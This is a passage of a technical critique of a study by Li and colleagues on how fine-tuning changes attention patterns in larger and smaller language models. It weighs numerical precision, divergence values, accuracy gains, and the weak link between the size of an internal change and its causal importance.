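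Numerical precision is a more plausible explanation. For Llama-2-7B's 6.7 billion parameters, an FP32 copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages would take about 81 GB, and the gradients and working weights another 27 GB. Li and colleagues ran every experiment on a single 80 GB graphics card. Unless some of this data was stored off the card, the 7B model was probably trained directly in BF16, which discards small updates. The 1B model would have needed only about 20 GB, so it could have been trained with FP32 weights. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, the weights moved 1.5 to 14 times further with an FP32 copy than without one. The effect should be weaker at the higher rate used here, but it could still explain part of the gap.

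The values for the 1B model also need checking. If the divergence is in nats, an average of 7 means that positions a head used to attend to typically receive about a thousandth of their former attention. That would be a drastic change for a short fine-tune, and repeating the run with a second seed would show whether it is repeatable. Another measure in the same paper compares the layers' features more directly, and its largest changes, about 0.7 to 0.9, were in the late layers of all four models. The gap between sizes may therefore be specific to attention patterns.

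Some of the evidence favours the claim that larger models change less. On the two sentiment datasets, fine-tuning raised the 7B model's accuracy by 91–96% of its starting value, compared with 22–34% for the 1B model. Having less to learn therefore does not explain why the 7B model changed less on those tasks. It may have needed smaller changes in attention, or more of its changes may have been in the feed-forward layers.

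The inference that smaller changes mean reusable features is the weakest part of the argument, and the paper's main result is evidence against it. The layers whose attention changed most did not necessarily contain the most important components, and Li and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance.
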